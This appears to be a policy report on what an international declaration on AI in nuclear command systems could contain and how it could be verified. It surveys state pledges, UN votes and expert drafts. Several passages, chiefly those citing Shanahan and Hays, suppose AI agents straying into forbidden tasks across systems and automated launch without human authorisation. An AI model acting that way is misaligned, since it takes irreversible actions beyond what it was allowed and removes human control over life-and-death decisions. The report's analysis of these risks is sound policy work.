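# What an international declaration on AI and nuclear weapons could contain, and how it could be monitored and verified

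## Nuclear command systems, AI and what a declaration can do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state warns, directs and holds back its nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most of them have said in some form that humans must control the use of these weapons. They have not settled what that means for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that detect an attack, prepare options and carry orders. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from July 2026, records no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines. An international declaration could provide some of these.

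The American nuclear command system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it is made up of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must provide what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls positive and negative control. Positive control means that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and negative control means that they never work otherwise.

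AI in the broad sense has been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). American computers processed air-defence radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellite software could distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from the background. Newer systems learn patterns from data, and their designers often cannot explain a particular output.

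States organise nuclear command differently. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes large, ageing networks in the United States and Russia, each under a single decision-maker, a simpler and newer system in China, and collective bodies in India and Pakistan. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the US definition includes the whole infrastructure. A promise about "AI in NC3" would therefore cover different things in the two countries unless the text listed the functions it covered.

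### From sensor to launch order

An American launch order would come at the end of a sequence: warning, assessment, consultation, decision, transmission, execution.

Missile warning begins with infrared satellites that detect a rocket's heat. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, northern England and elsewhere then track the missile. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but it shows how warning works. Warning has three parts: detecting an event against background noise, judging whether it is a threat, and notifying command centres. Each part has a rate of false reports that the military can adjust but never bring to zero. For regional warning, where missiles may land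 within minutes, the military accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. Strategic warning has to be nearly free of them, so the US looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, normally infrared and radar.

AI could combine these feeds faster and separate missiles from debris, solar glare or decoys. It would not remove the trade-off, because someone still has to choose how much evidence counts as an alarm. It could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because a fault in a model that processes both the satellite and radar data can corrupt both confirmations.

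NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace command, judges whether North America is under attack. Software calculates trajectories, impact points and the time remaining, and analysts compare the tracks with intelligence. AI could also estimate the purpose of an attack. In parts of the warning system, people still check one another by voice. In the regional network that Hayes describes, operators announce a launch on a conference line and poll the participants. An operator there must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. This matters for a clause on human control because the rules themselves allow a human check to be reduced under pressure.

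The president consults the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command in a series of scripted conferences. The president chooses from prepared strike plans or from options that planners adapt to the crisis. AI could draft those options, rank targets or simulate how an adversary would respond.

The president alone makes the decision. Military advisers may offer advice but must then transmit the order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. Software has no formal part in this step, though it may have shaped everything the president has seen by then.

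The Pentagon's command centre transmits the decision as short encrypted messages over several routes, including aircraft that relay very-low-frequency signals to submerged submarines. Programs already compose these messages once a person has decided. AI could reroute them around jamming or damage. Hays lists a less obvious danger, which is that automatic rerouting could leave a key decision-maker out of the conversation, and authority would then shift without anyone having chosen this.

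Crews execute launch orders. They authenticate the message and act in pairs under a two-person rule. Most US weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right codes. Nobody can disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo. AI could look for anomalies in the authentication process or, in principle, replace the crew. Hays observes that the designers of the locks slowed the process on purpose, and software built for speed would work against that.

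### Where launch authority ends and the other uses begin

Saltini and colleagues sort the likely uses of AI into strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, which means updating and reordering target lists as intelligence arrives. None of these uses includes launch authority, the power to order or carry out nuclear use, but they feed into one another. When a sensor signals a launch, decision-support software projects the missile's path and likely damage, and targeting software reorders the response options. If the sensor is wrong, the president can receive a well-organised set of options based on its error.

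The usual vocabulary for human control applies to the last action only. The Arms Control Association takes its definition of "in the loop" from a 2012 Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, under which the system needs a person to select and authorise the target. A person "on the loop" can stop the action but does not have to approve it. In a fully automated system nobody has either role. Carried over to nuclear weapons, the three would look like this:

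- *In the loop:* software assembles a strike plan and a launch message, and the missile stays in its silo unless the president gives the order and the crew carries it out.
- *On the loop:* confirmed detection of an attack starts a countdown to launch, and an officer has a few minutes to cancel it.
- *Fully automated:* a computer treats the loss of contact with the leadership as proof of attack and launches without asking anyone.

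A promise to keep a human in the loop rules out the second and third arrangements but allows the first, even where AI produced all the evidence the president relied on. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias, and short deadlines make this more likely. Hays's illustrative ranking of risks reflects this. The highest category includes AI-directed strikes without human authorisation and crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they are short of time. Predictive maintenance and training simulators are in the lowest. The ranking is one expert's judgement, but it is a reasonable first sketch of where limits should be strictest.

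*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority, from NC3, the means of exercising it. US doctrine divides command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Automated launch falls under directing the forces, and Shanahan considers it "relatively easy to proscribe". The indirect ways AI could contribute to a launch are harder to address.

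Shanahan describes four risks AI poses to nuclear command systems. An error in one model can spread to others that use its output. AI in neighbouring conventional systems, such as intelligence sensors, can change what leaders believe without their knowing that AI was involved. Staff may use a language model for routine analysis that later appears in a nuclear assessment without attribution. And AI agents, programs that act across several systems on their own, are easier to set to a task than to keep away from forbidden ones.

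These are plausible mechanisms rather than recorded events, and Shanahan concedes that no simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis. The article's unfavorable assessment of language models also dates from September 2025, but its argument about hidden routes would still apply to better models. More accurate software would probably earn more trust, and people would then scrutinize its remaining errors less. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, has contributed to assessments behind nuclear options. One government could adopt that rule alone, and a declaration could make it common practice.

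Experts disagree about how far states have already integrated AI into NC3. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration had begun, inferring this mostly from official statements and laboratory partnerships.

### Why minutes matter

A launch-on-warning posture allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Its appeal is that missiles in fixed silos, and the command system itself, might not survive a first strike. The Congressional Research Service estimated in a 2024 primer that a long-range missile would take around 30 minutes to reach US territory, and one fired from a submarine closer to shore about half that. A president who wanted to respond before impact would have even less time to complete the entire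 sequence, from identification to launch.

The alternative is to wait. If the warning was false, no warheads arrive, and the state discovers the error before it has launched anything. Under launch on warning, that proof comes too late, so false alarms matter much more to states with this option.

Some states have far less than half an hour. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister as saying the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time to consult anyone, which creates obvious pressure to let software make the judgment.

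AI could relieve the time pressure or add to it. Hays accepts that clearer warning data might leave time for longer conferences with more people. But if AI shortens assessment, planners could just as easily come to expect a faster decision, and adversaries could prepare for one. A commitment on warning systems would do more good if it specified how the saved time should be used.

US officials often use "launch under attack" to mean a launch before any warhead has landed, whereas Hays uses it to mean a response after the first detonations. The United States deliberately leaves unclear which option it would choose.

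### What form an agreement could take

States could put the same sentence about AI into documents of very different legal weight.

| Form | Who adopts it | Legal effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Any governments that choose to join | Not binding; breaking it has a political cost | The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy |
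| General Assembly resolution | A vote open to all UN members, with no veto | Generally a recommendation; it can request reports and keep a subject on the agenda | Resolution 79/239 on military AI, which drew written comments from Russia and Pakistan |
| Security Council endorsement | At least nine of fifteen members, with no veto from the five permanent ones | Depends on the wording: the Council can welcome a text or make parts of it binding on all UN members | Resolution 984 of 1995, which took note of the nuclear powers' security assurances to other states |
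| Treaty | States that sign and ratify it | Binds its parties | The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |

A declaration needs no ratification and can include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the NPT, but agreement can still be hard to get. The first version of the 2023 declaration contained a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that the updated version, which the United States asked other states to back, omitted this sentence after officials from non-nuclear-armed states had questioned the principle.

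Its contents could fall under five headings:

1. **Human control.** Governments would name the actions that people must perform and the steps at which they must perform them.
2. **Limits on uses of AI.** These could range from a ban on automated launch to testing standards for warning software. Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept blanket bans on capabilities that promise an advantage, and suggest rules of conduct as another route.
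3. **Duties for companies.** Suppliers could accept conditions on nuclear uses of their models, test them before delivery and give notice when a model changes.
4. **Dialogue and reporting.** This covers talks, hotlines, notifications and regular national reports.
5. **Review.** States would meet at fixed intervals to update the text. Each could also carry out a fail-safe review, an examination of its own safeguards against unauthorised, mistaken or inadvertent nuclear use.

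Monitoring means collecting information about what a state or company does, for example through reports, reviews or satellite photographs of a missile field. This information does not by itself establish that a state has kept its word. Verification means using it, under agreed rules, to judge whether a commitment is being kept, for example by counting missile silos under rules that both sides have accepted and comparing the total with a treaty limit.

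AI in NC3 cannot be counted so easily. The systems are secret, and in the United States even the directives for certifying them are classified, according to Hays. Many also serve conventional forces, so an inspector checking a nuclear promise would see much else that the host wants to hide. A technician can also replace a model without changing anything visible from outside, so an inspection proves little about what software is running the next day. Even perfect inspection of the launch controls would miss most uses of AI, which come much earlier, in the sensors, the summaries and the lists of options.

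## What governments have said and how they voted

Most official promises of human control cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few extend to the sensors, summaries and option lists where AI is most likely to be used. The difference between a narrow promise and a broader one is often a few words. The exact wording matters because a government can probably sign a sentence again if its lawyers and military have already cleared it. Votes are weaker evidence of what a government would sign, because a delegation votes on a whole text and may oppose it over a paragraph unrelated to human control.

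### The promises side by side

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had set up, recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. Most nuclear-armed states have since made some such statement, and the Arms Control Association has collected them. Read literally, the main texts extend to different stages of a launch:

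| Text | Main words | The decision | Carrying it out | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Assumed | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Almost the same sentence | Assumed | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No | No |
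| China's white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Implied | Yes | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | No | No |
| US national report, May 2026 | a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Russia's national report, 2026 | human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
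| Pakistan, comment to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes | No | No |

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the broadest commitment, in a working paper for the NPT review conference of August 2022. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Executing" covers the transmission of an order and the crews who act on it. "Informing" covers most of what happens before the decision, such as a satellite's report of a launch, the judgement that an attack is real, or the list of strike options prepared for the president. The commitment does not explicitly cover the decision itself, but it implies that a person makes it.

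The weakness is that each state can interpret the word "critical" for itself. Warning software discards too many sensor readings as noise for people to approve each one, so no state with modern satellites could comply if discarding a reading counted as a critical action. If only the final attack assessment counted, a state could keep its promise even if a model selected everything the assessors saw. A declaration that borrowed this wording would need to list the actions that count.

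The United States has reworded the promise several times. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, refers to a human "in the loop" rather than "human control and involvement", and it covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. Congress wrote a narrower policy into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. This policy does not cover informing those decisions. But the word "positive" is useful, because an officer who merely lets a countdown run out has taken no positive action.

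In its national report for the NPT review conference in May 2026, the Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but it dropped the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". The 2022 wording requires a person to take part in each critical action, while under the new wording one person somewhere in the chain might be enough. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the change may be only tidier drafting, but a government that wanted more room for automation could use the new wording to justify it.

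The British and French positions have changed less. In June 2022, two months before the joint paper, the UK promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This was not a promise to keep AI out of those systems. France's 2026 report to the review conference simply refers back to the joint commitment.

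The 2022 sentence reappeared almost unchanged in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, according to the Arms Control Association, which lists no endorsement from Russia, China or India.

China made its most specific commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep the commitment while approving a response that software had drafted to an attack that software had wrongly detected.

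China went somewhat further in its arms control white paper of November 2025, saying it was essential that humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems stay under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This covers the weapons themselves as well as the decision, and is close to the American idea of negative control. However, the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons or cover warning or advice, and China did not define "relevant".

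Russia told the 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. This statement is broader in scope than any other nuclear-armed state's, but it describes what humans must do more loosely than most, because a human judgment can be decisive and still rely on information produced by a machine. The English text is an unofficial machine translation, so individual words may not be reliable.

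India's wording narrowed during 2026. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, which could include decisions to raise alert levels or move warheads. In October the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari said India espouses this principle and conceded that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

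Pakistan's comment to the UN covers only decisions on nuclear use, but Pakistan also committed on paper to human involvement in warning and advice when it endorsed the Blueprint. This is demanding for a country that had under a minute to judge an incoming Indian missile in 2025. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

### Two objections to the principle

The United States left the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons out of the updated 2023 Political Declaration after officials from non-nuclear-armed states questioned the principle. They worried that promising a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons could sound like agreeing that a human may use them, and so lend legitimacy to their use. A government that regards any nuclear use as unlawful would then be accepting, in a document about AI, a practice it wants to outlaw. The United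 States wanted as many states as possible to sign a text that dealt mostly with conventional forces, and the nuclear sentence was a small part of it.

The objection is fair, but careful drafting can answer most of it. States can say that a safeguard applies until nuclear weapons are eliminated and that it does not imply approval of their use. The General Assembly did this in 2025, and in December 2026 even the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. Drafting cannot remove the suspicion that nuclear-armed states will offer promises about AI in place of disarmament.

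In its comment on General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI, Russia accepted that human control over weapons systems that use AI is "an important constraint", described several ways of exercising that control, and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed putting certain terms into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. These terms include "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

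The objection has some merit. "Meaningful" could require an hour of deliberation with access to the raw data, or only a commander's signature on a recommendation that nobody has time to read. States that disagree about what the term means can all sign a declaration that uses it and later accuse one another of breaking it. But Russia's own terms, "decisive role" and "strict oversight", are no better defined, and a state that rejects every term as undefined without offering a definition can delay agreement indefinitely.

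The practical solution is for a declaration to name the specific acts people must perform. "The head of state or a designated successor gives the order, and at least two people authenticate it before launch" contains none of the terms Russia rejects, and is stricter than most sentences that use them. States with collective command bodies would need their own version. Pakistan, which asked all nuclear-weapon states to endorse "meaningful human control", would have to give up the word "meaningful" but would get a requirement that can be tested.

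### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico took the subject to the UN in 2025, submitting a draft resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, Mexico (2025) described the possibility that AI could take decisions on nuclear use as a once unimaginable reality. The Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

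In the first three of the preamble's nine paragraphs, the Assembly reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that they are not used, recalls an earlier call for states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, and says that measures to reduce nuclear risk are urgent but do not replace disarmament. In the fourth, it notes that states are adding AI to weapons and to the systems that support them. Its main concern, in the fifth, is that decision-making driven by AI could reduce human oversight, distort what leaders see and shorten the time they have to respond, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. The sixth lists technical faults, including malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination (plausible but false output).

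In paragraphs seven and eight, the Assembly quotes a narrow promise by China and the United States on "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and a broader one by France and the United Kingdom on informing and executing such decisions. The United States had also signed the broader promise, in 2022, but the Assembly does not mention this. It urges "other similar explicit declarations" in the paragraph on the China–US promise, so it presents the narrower promise as the model. The ninth paragraph concerns a possible benefit of AI, its use in verifying disarmament.

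Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons, humans keep control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not these contain AI. The verb is strong for a body whose resolutions are generally recommendations. The paragraph applies to whole systems, where the China–US sentence applies to a single decision, and on the broad American definition of NC3 that includes warning. "Oversight" asks for less than control, however: someone who audits a program once a month oversees it.
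2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that put human control into effect and rule out systems that would "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums of these measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". This is the nearest thing to a reporting clause in any of the official texts. Since "nuclear-weapon states" is the NPT's term for the P5, a strict reading leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.
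3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and leaves the work to existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums. It sets no deadline and puts none of them in charge.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, the 81st.

The ban in the second paragraph would not cover a model that gives a president false evidence of an attack, because such a model does not "initiate" a decision in the ordinary sense. Only the broad demand for control over systems covers that case, and the Assembly did not explain what control over a warning system would involve.

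The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore institute RSIS, finds that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, seem to have abstained.

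States did not vote separately on the demand for human control, so the six votes against the resolution cannot be counted as votes against that principle. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament advocacy group Reaching Critical Will, shows separate votes on only two paragraphs. The Assembly kept the preamble's list of AI's technical faults by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the paragraph on the agenda item by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

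France, the United Kingdom and the United States explained their position jointly. They are unlikely to have objected to human control itself, since they had promised it for more stages of a launch than China or Russia had. The resolution went beyond their existing promises by calling for doctrine to be published and reported on, covering whole command systems, and providing for a return to the subject the following year. They more likely objected to these additions, though this is an inference from the texts.

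On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations does not list China, France, India, Pakistan or the United Kingdom among the states that opposed it or abstained. These governments evidently tolerate a UN discussion of military AI but not one aimed at their nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions.

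Some governments without nuclear weapons also had reservations, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the list of technical faults. It said that malfunction and intrusion are risks of any digital system, and that the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. It also said the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons or explain concretely how the follow-up should work. Japan praised Mexico's consultations but abstained, citing the need to balance AI's risks against its opportunities.

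Egypt made the opposite complaint. It voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to find common ground, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "turn[ed] their back" on it. The concessions won over states such as Switzerland, which said it voted for the text because it was more balanced, but gained no nuclear-armed supporters. A milder declaration might therefore do no better in the same forum.

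RSIS nonetheless sees the resolution as a platform for continuing talks on the human role in nuclear command. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is less optimistic and describes it as a cautious step limited by great-power rivalry and uneven commitments. The 81st session should have been the first test, though the 2025 text required only that the subject appear on the provisional agenda. Tewari's speech of 19 October 2026 shows that delegates in the First Committee raised the subject, but it is unclear whether they adopted a second resolution or what else came of the agenda item.

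### Shenzhen and the ban treaty conference

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Two months earlier, their governments had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). On 20 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a second version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

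A nuclear strike is clearly a major military operation, so the understanding should cover it. But the understanding is weaker than the sentence Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, because Bessent spoke of human involvement rather than human control, and an officer who only watches a countdown is involved. The first version also has AI making the decisions, with people taking some part in them. Bessent mentioned nuclear weapons as a separate topic of the talks (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), and Trump told reporters only that the two sides had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

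The Chinese account is different again. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That refers to AI in general, and could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, and they have yet to settle which actions count as major.

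Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin made a written declaration that day, but it does not mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers four points: reform of the UN, supplies of refined petroleum, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Chinese and Russian governments published the declaration first, and Daily Sabah reported that day that the White House had not yet released any document.

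The declaration still matters because the three countries have most of the world's warheads, and a dialogue on nuclear risk is an obvious place to raise AI in command systems. They have few other places to raise the issue, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The three leaders have so far promised to talk but have not said when or about which risks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told reporters that the summit could at best begin a process.

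Two weeks later, on 4 December, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference in New York. The treaty has been in force since 2021, and 75 countries have ratified it. In their declaration, the parties called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". The nuclear powers have not mentioned early warning by name in their own promises. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference. The declaration is therefore evidence of what non-nuclear states want, but not of what the nuclear powers would accept. It does suggest that states that want to abolish nuclear weapons could support a text on human control.

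### The widest sentence the five could sign

On this record the P5 could probably all sign a sentence along these lines:

> Each of us will maintain human control over every decision to use nuclear weapons, and over the weapons systems that carry it out.

The part about decisions repeats what China and the United States affirmed in 2024. The United Kingdom and France have promised more than that, and Russia's reference to a "decisive role" for human judgment is compatible with the 2024 statement. The part about weapons systems has weaker support. The United States, the United Kingdom and France have promised human involvement in executing decisions. China has written that relevant weapons systems must be under human control, and Russia has called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but both were writing about military AI in general. Chinese and Russian diplomats might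 resist applying those words to nuclear forces. If they did, the fallback would be to include only the 2024 sentence.

To implement such a clause, each state would publish the acts a person must perform and the office that performs them. The United States could name the president's order and the crew's authentication, and describe both without revealing a code or a location. This would rule out a computer that launches on its own. A state could still argue that a person who can cancel a countdown "controls" the decision. The phrase Congress used, "positive human actions", would exclude that reading if the five states accepted it. Nothing in the Russian or Chinese texts conflicts with that phrase, although neither government has said it would agree.

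China and Russia have never clearly accepted a duty that covers warning and advice, and the states that have accepted one did not define "critical". Adding "informing" to the common sentence would therefore risk losing China's and Russia's signatures over a word whose meaning is unsettled. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan could instead put the word in an annex that lists the actions they have in mind and is open for other states to join.

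This wording is not evidence of how nuclear forces operate. The governments promise to "maintain" or "retain" human control, or say that it will "remain", and these verbs describe what they believe they already do. No state has identified a system or a use of AI that it gave up to keep its promise. Two countries could sign the same declaration while officers in one compare the satellite and radar tracks themselves and officers in the other read an AI model's summary of them. A person would make the decision in both countries, and an outsider could not tell from the declaration which country used the model.

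## What expert and civil society drafts propose

Governments have mostly not said what human control requires before the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts and campaigners have tried to specify this, and four of their texts contain most of the clauses a declaration could use. Two are policy papers for officials, and two are public appeals led by Nobel laureates.

### Who wrote the drafts

The most detailed draft is the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It came out of unofficial talks among experts from the P5, which the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran from 2022 to 2024. The talks included four meetings in person, several online, and consultations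 with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. Russian experts missed the opening meeting because of the war in Ukraine, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks* (2022). Experts from all five countries, including military officials and AI specialists, attended the last meeting, in Geneva in December 2024.

People from rival states discussed specific clauses in the talks, and the framework puts those clauses in writing. It is less clear how far the experts agreed. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), a summary of the December meeting, says that participants expressed conflicting views and that the summary is "not a consensus document".

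The organisers' accounts differ on which kinds of AI the experts would allow. According to the Geneva centre, the experts wanted to keep neural networks, the technology behind language models and most image recognition, out of military systems, especially nuclear ones. They would have allowed older, rules-based software to support decisions if people could check it against another source. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) applies this second-source rule to "probabilistic" AI, a term that normally includes neural networks, and the framework does the same. The framework would therefore allow warning systems to use, with that check, most of the modern AI that the Geneva version would ban.

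An expert's agreement does not commit a government, either. The experts who worked on the framework considered full transparency about algorithms "utopian" and wanted to begin with explainability, meaning that operators can understand how a system reached its output. But Russia has told the UN that it does not want the word "explainability" in international agreements. At an online meeting in June 2024, the experts themselves noted that the P5 had been unable to agree even on a general declaration of human responsibility for nuclear use. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) lists their explanations for the P5's caution: secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and denial that any risk existed.

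The Chicago declaration came from a three-day conference in July 2025, on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. According to the University of Chicago, 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts back the appeal. The declaration, which the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) addressed to world leaders, devotes one paragraph to AI and also covers nuclear testing, missile defence and weapons in space.

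A larger assembly met at the Vatican a year later and adopted the Rome Declaration on 16 July 2026. Its more than 200 participants included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations and 20 AI leaders, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Staff attendance does not commit those companies to anything in the text. The organisers had written some of the declaration beforehand. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) quotes a sentence from the preparatory materials about "an equally dangerous AI race" that appears word for word in the final preamble.

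The Rome text is a single document that circulates under two titles. British Pugwash, part of an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, published it as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), with "Humanity at the Threshold" as the second part of the title. The Vatican's news service used a much longer title that begins "Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace". Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) gives that longer title and quotes a sentence from the same preamble. The copies differ by a few words, but the differences do not change the requests to states about AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' copy, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), includes a call to "strengthen strategic stability" that the other copies lack. It also misspells the title of the papal encyclical, so it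 may be an earlier draft.

The last of the four is the October 2025 report by Su and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI. The German foreign ministry paid for the project. The researchers worked from official statements, policy documents and academic writing, and consulted experts and officials. They offer a list of options rather than a draft agreement:

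- **Studying the risks.** Nuclear-armed states would identify which properties of AI systems they find destabilising. A UN study could collect governments' views, and states that already cooperate could develop a shared method of assessing AI in their nuclear forces.
- **Agreeing on principles.** More states would endorse human control, perhaps by reviving the sentence that the United States dropped from its 2023 declaration. They could add standards for testing and regular updates.
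- **Regulating at home.** Governments would set stricter rules for riskier systems, as the European Union does for civilian AI, and could require a way to shut a model down.
- **Limiting weapons and conduct.** States would ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems and agree on rules for dangerous military encounters, modelled on Soviet–American agreements of 1972 and 1989.
- **Communicating.** Pairs of states would set up hotlines for AI incidents. Each nuclear-armed state would publish a declaration on its use of AI, and the UN Security Council could endorse a joint one.
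- **Using AI to reduce nuclear risk.** Examples include detecting illicit nuclear activity and training officials to recognise AI-generated fakes.

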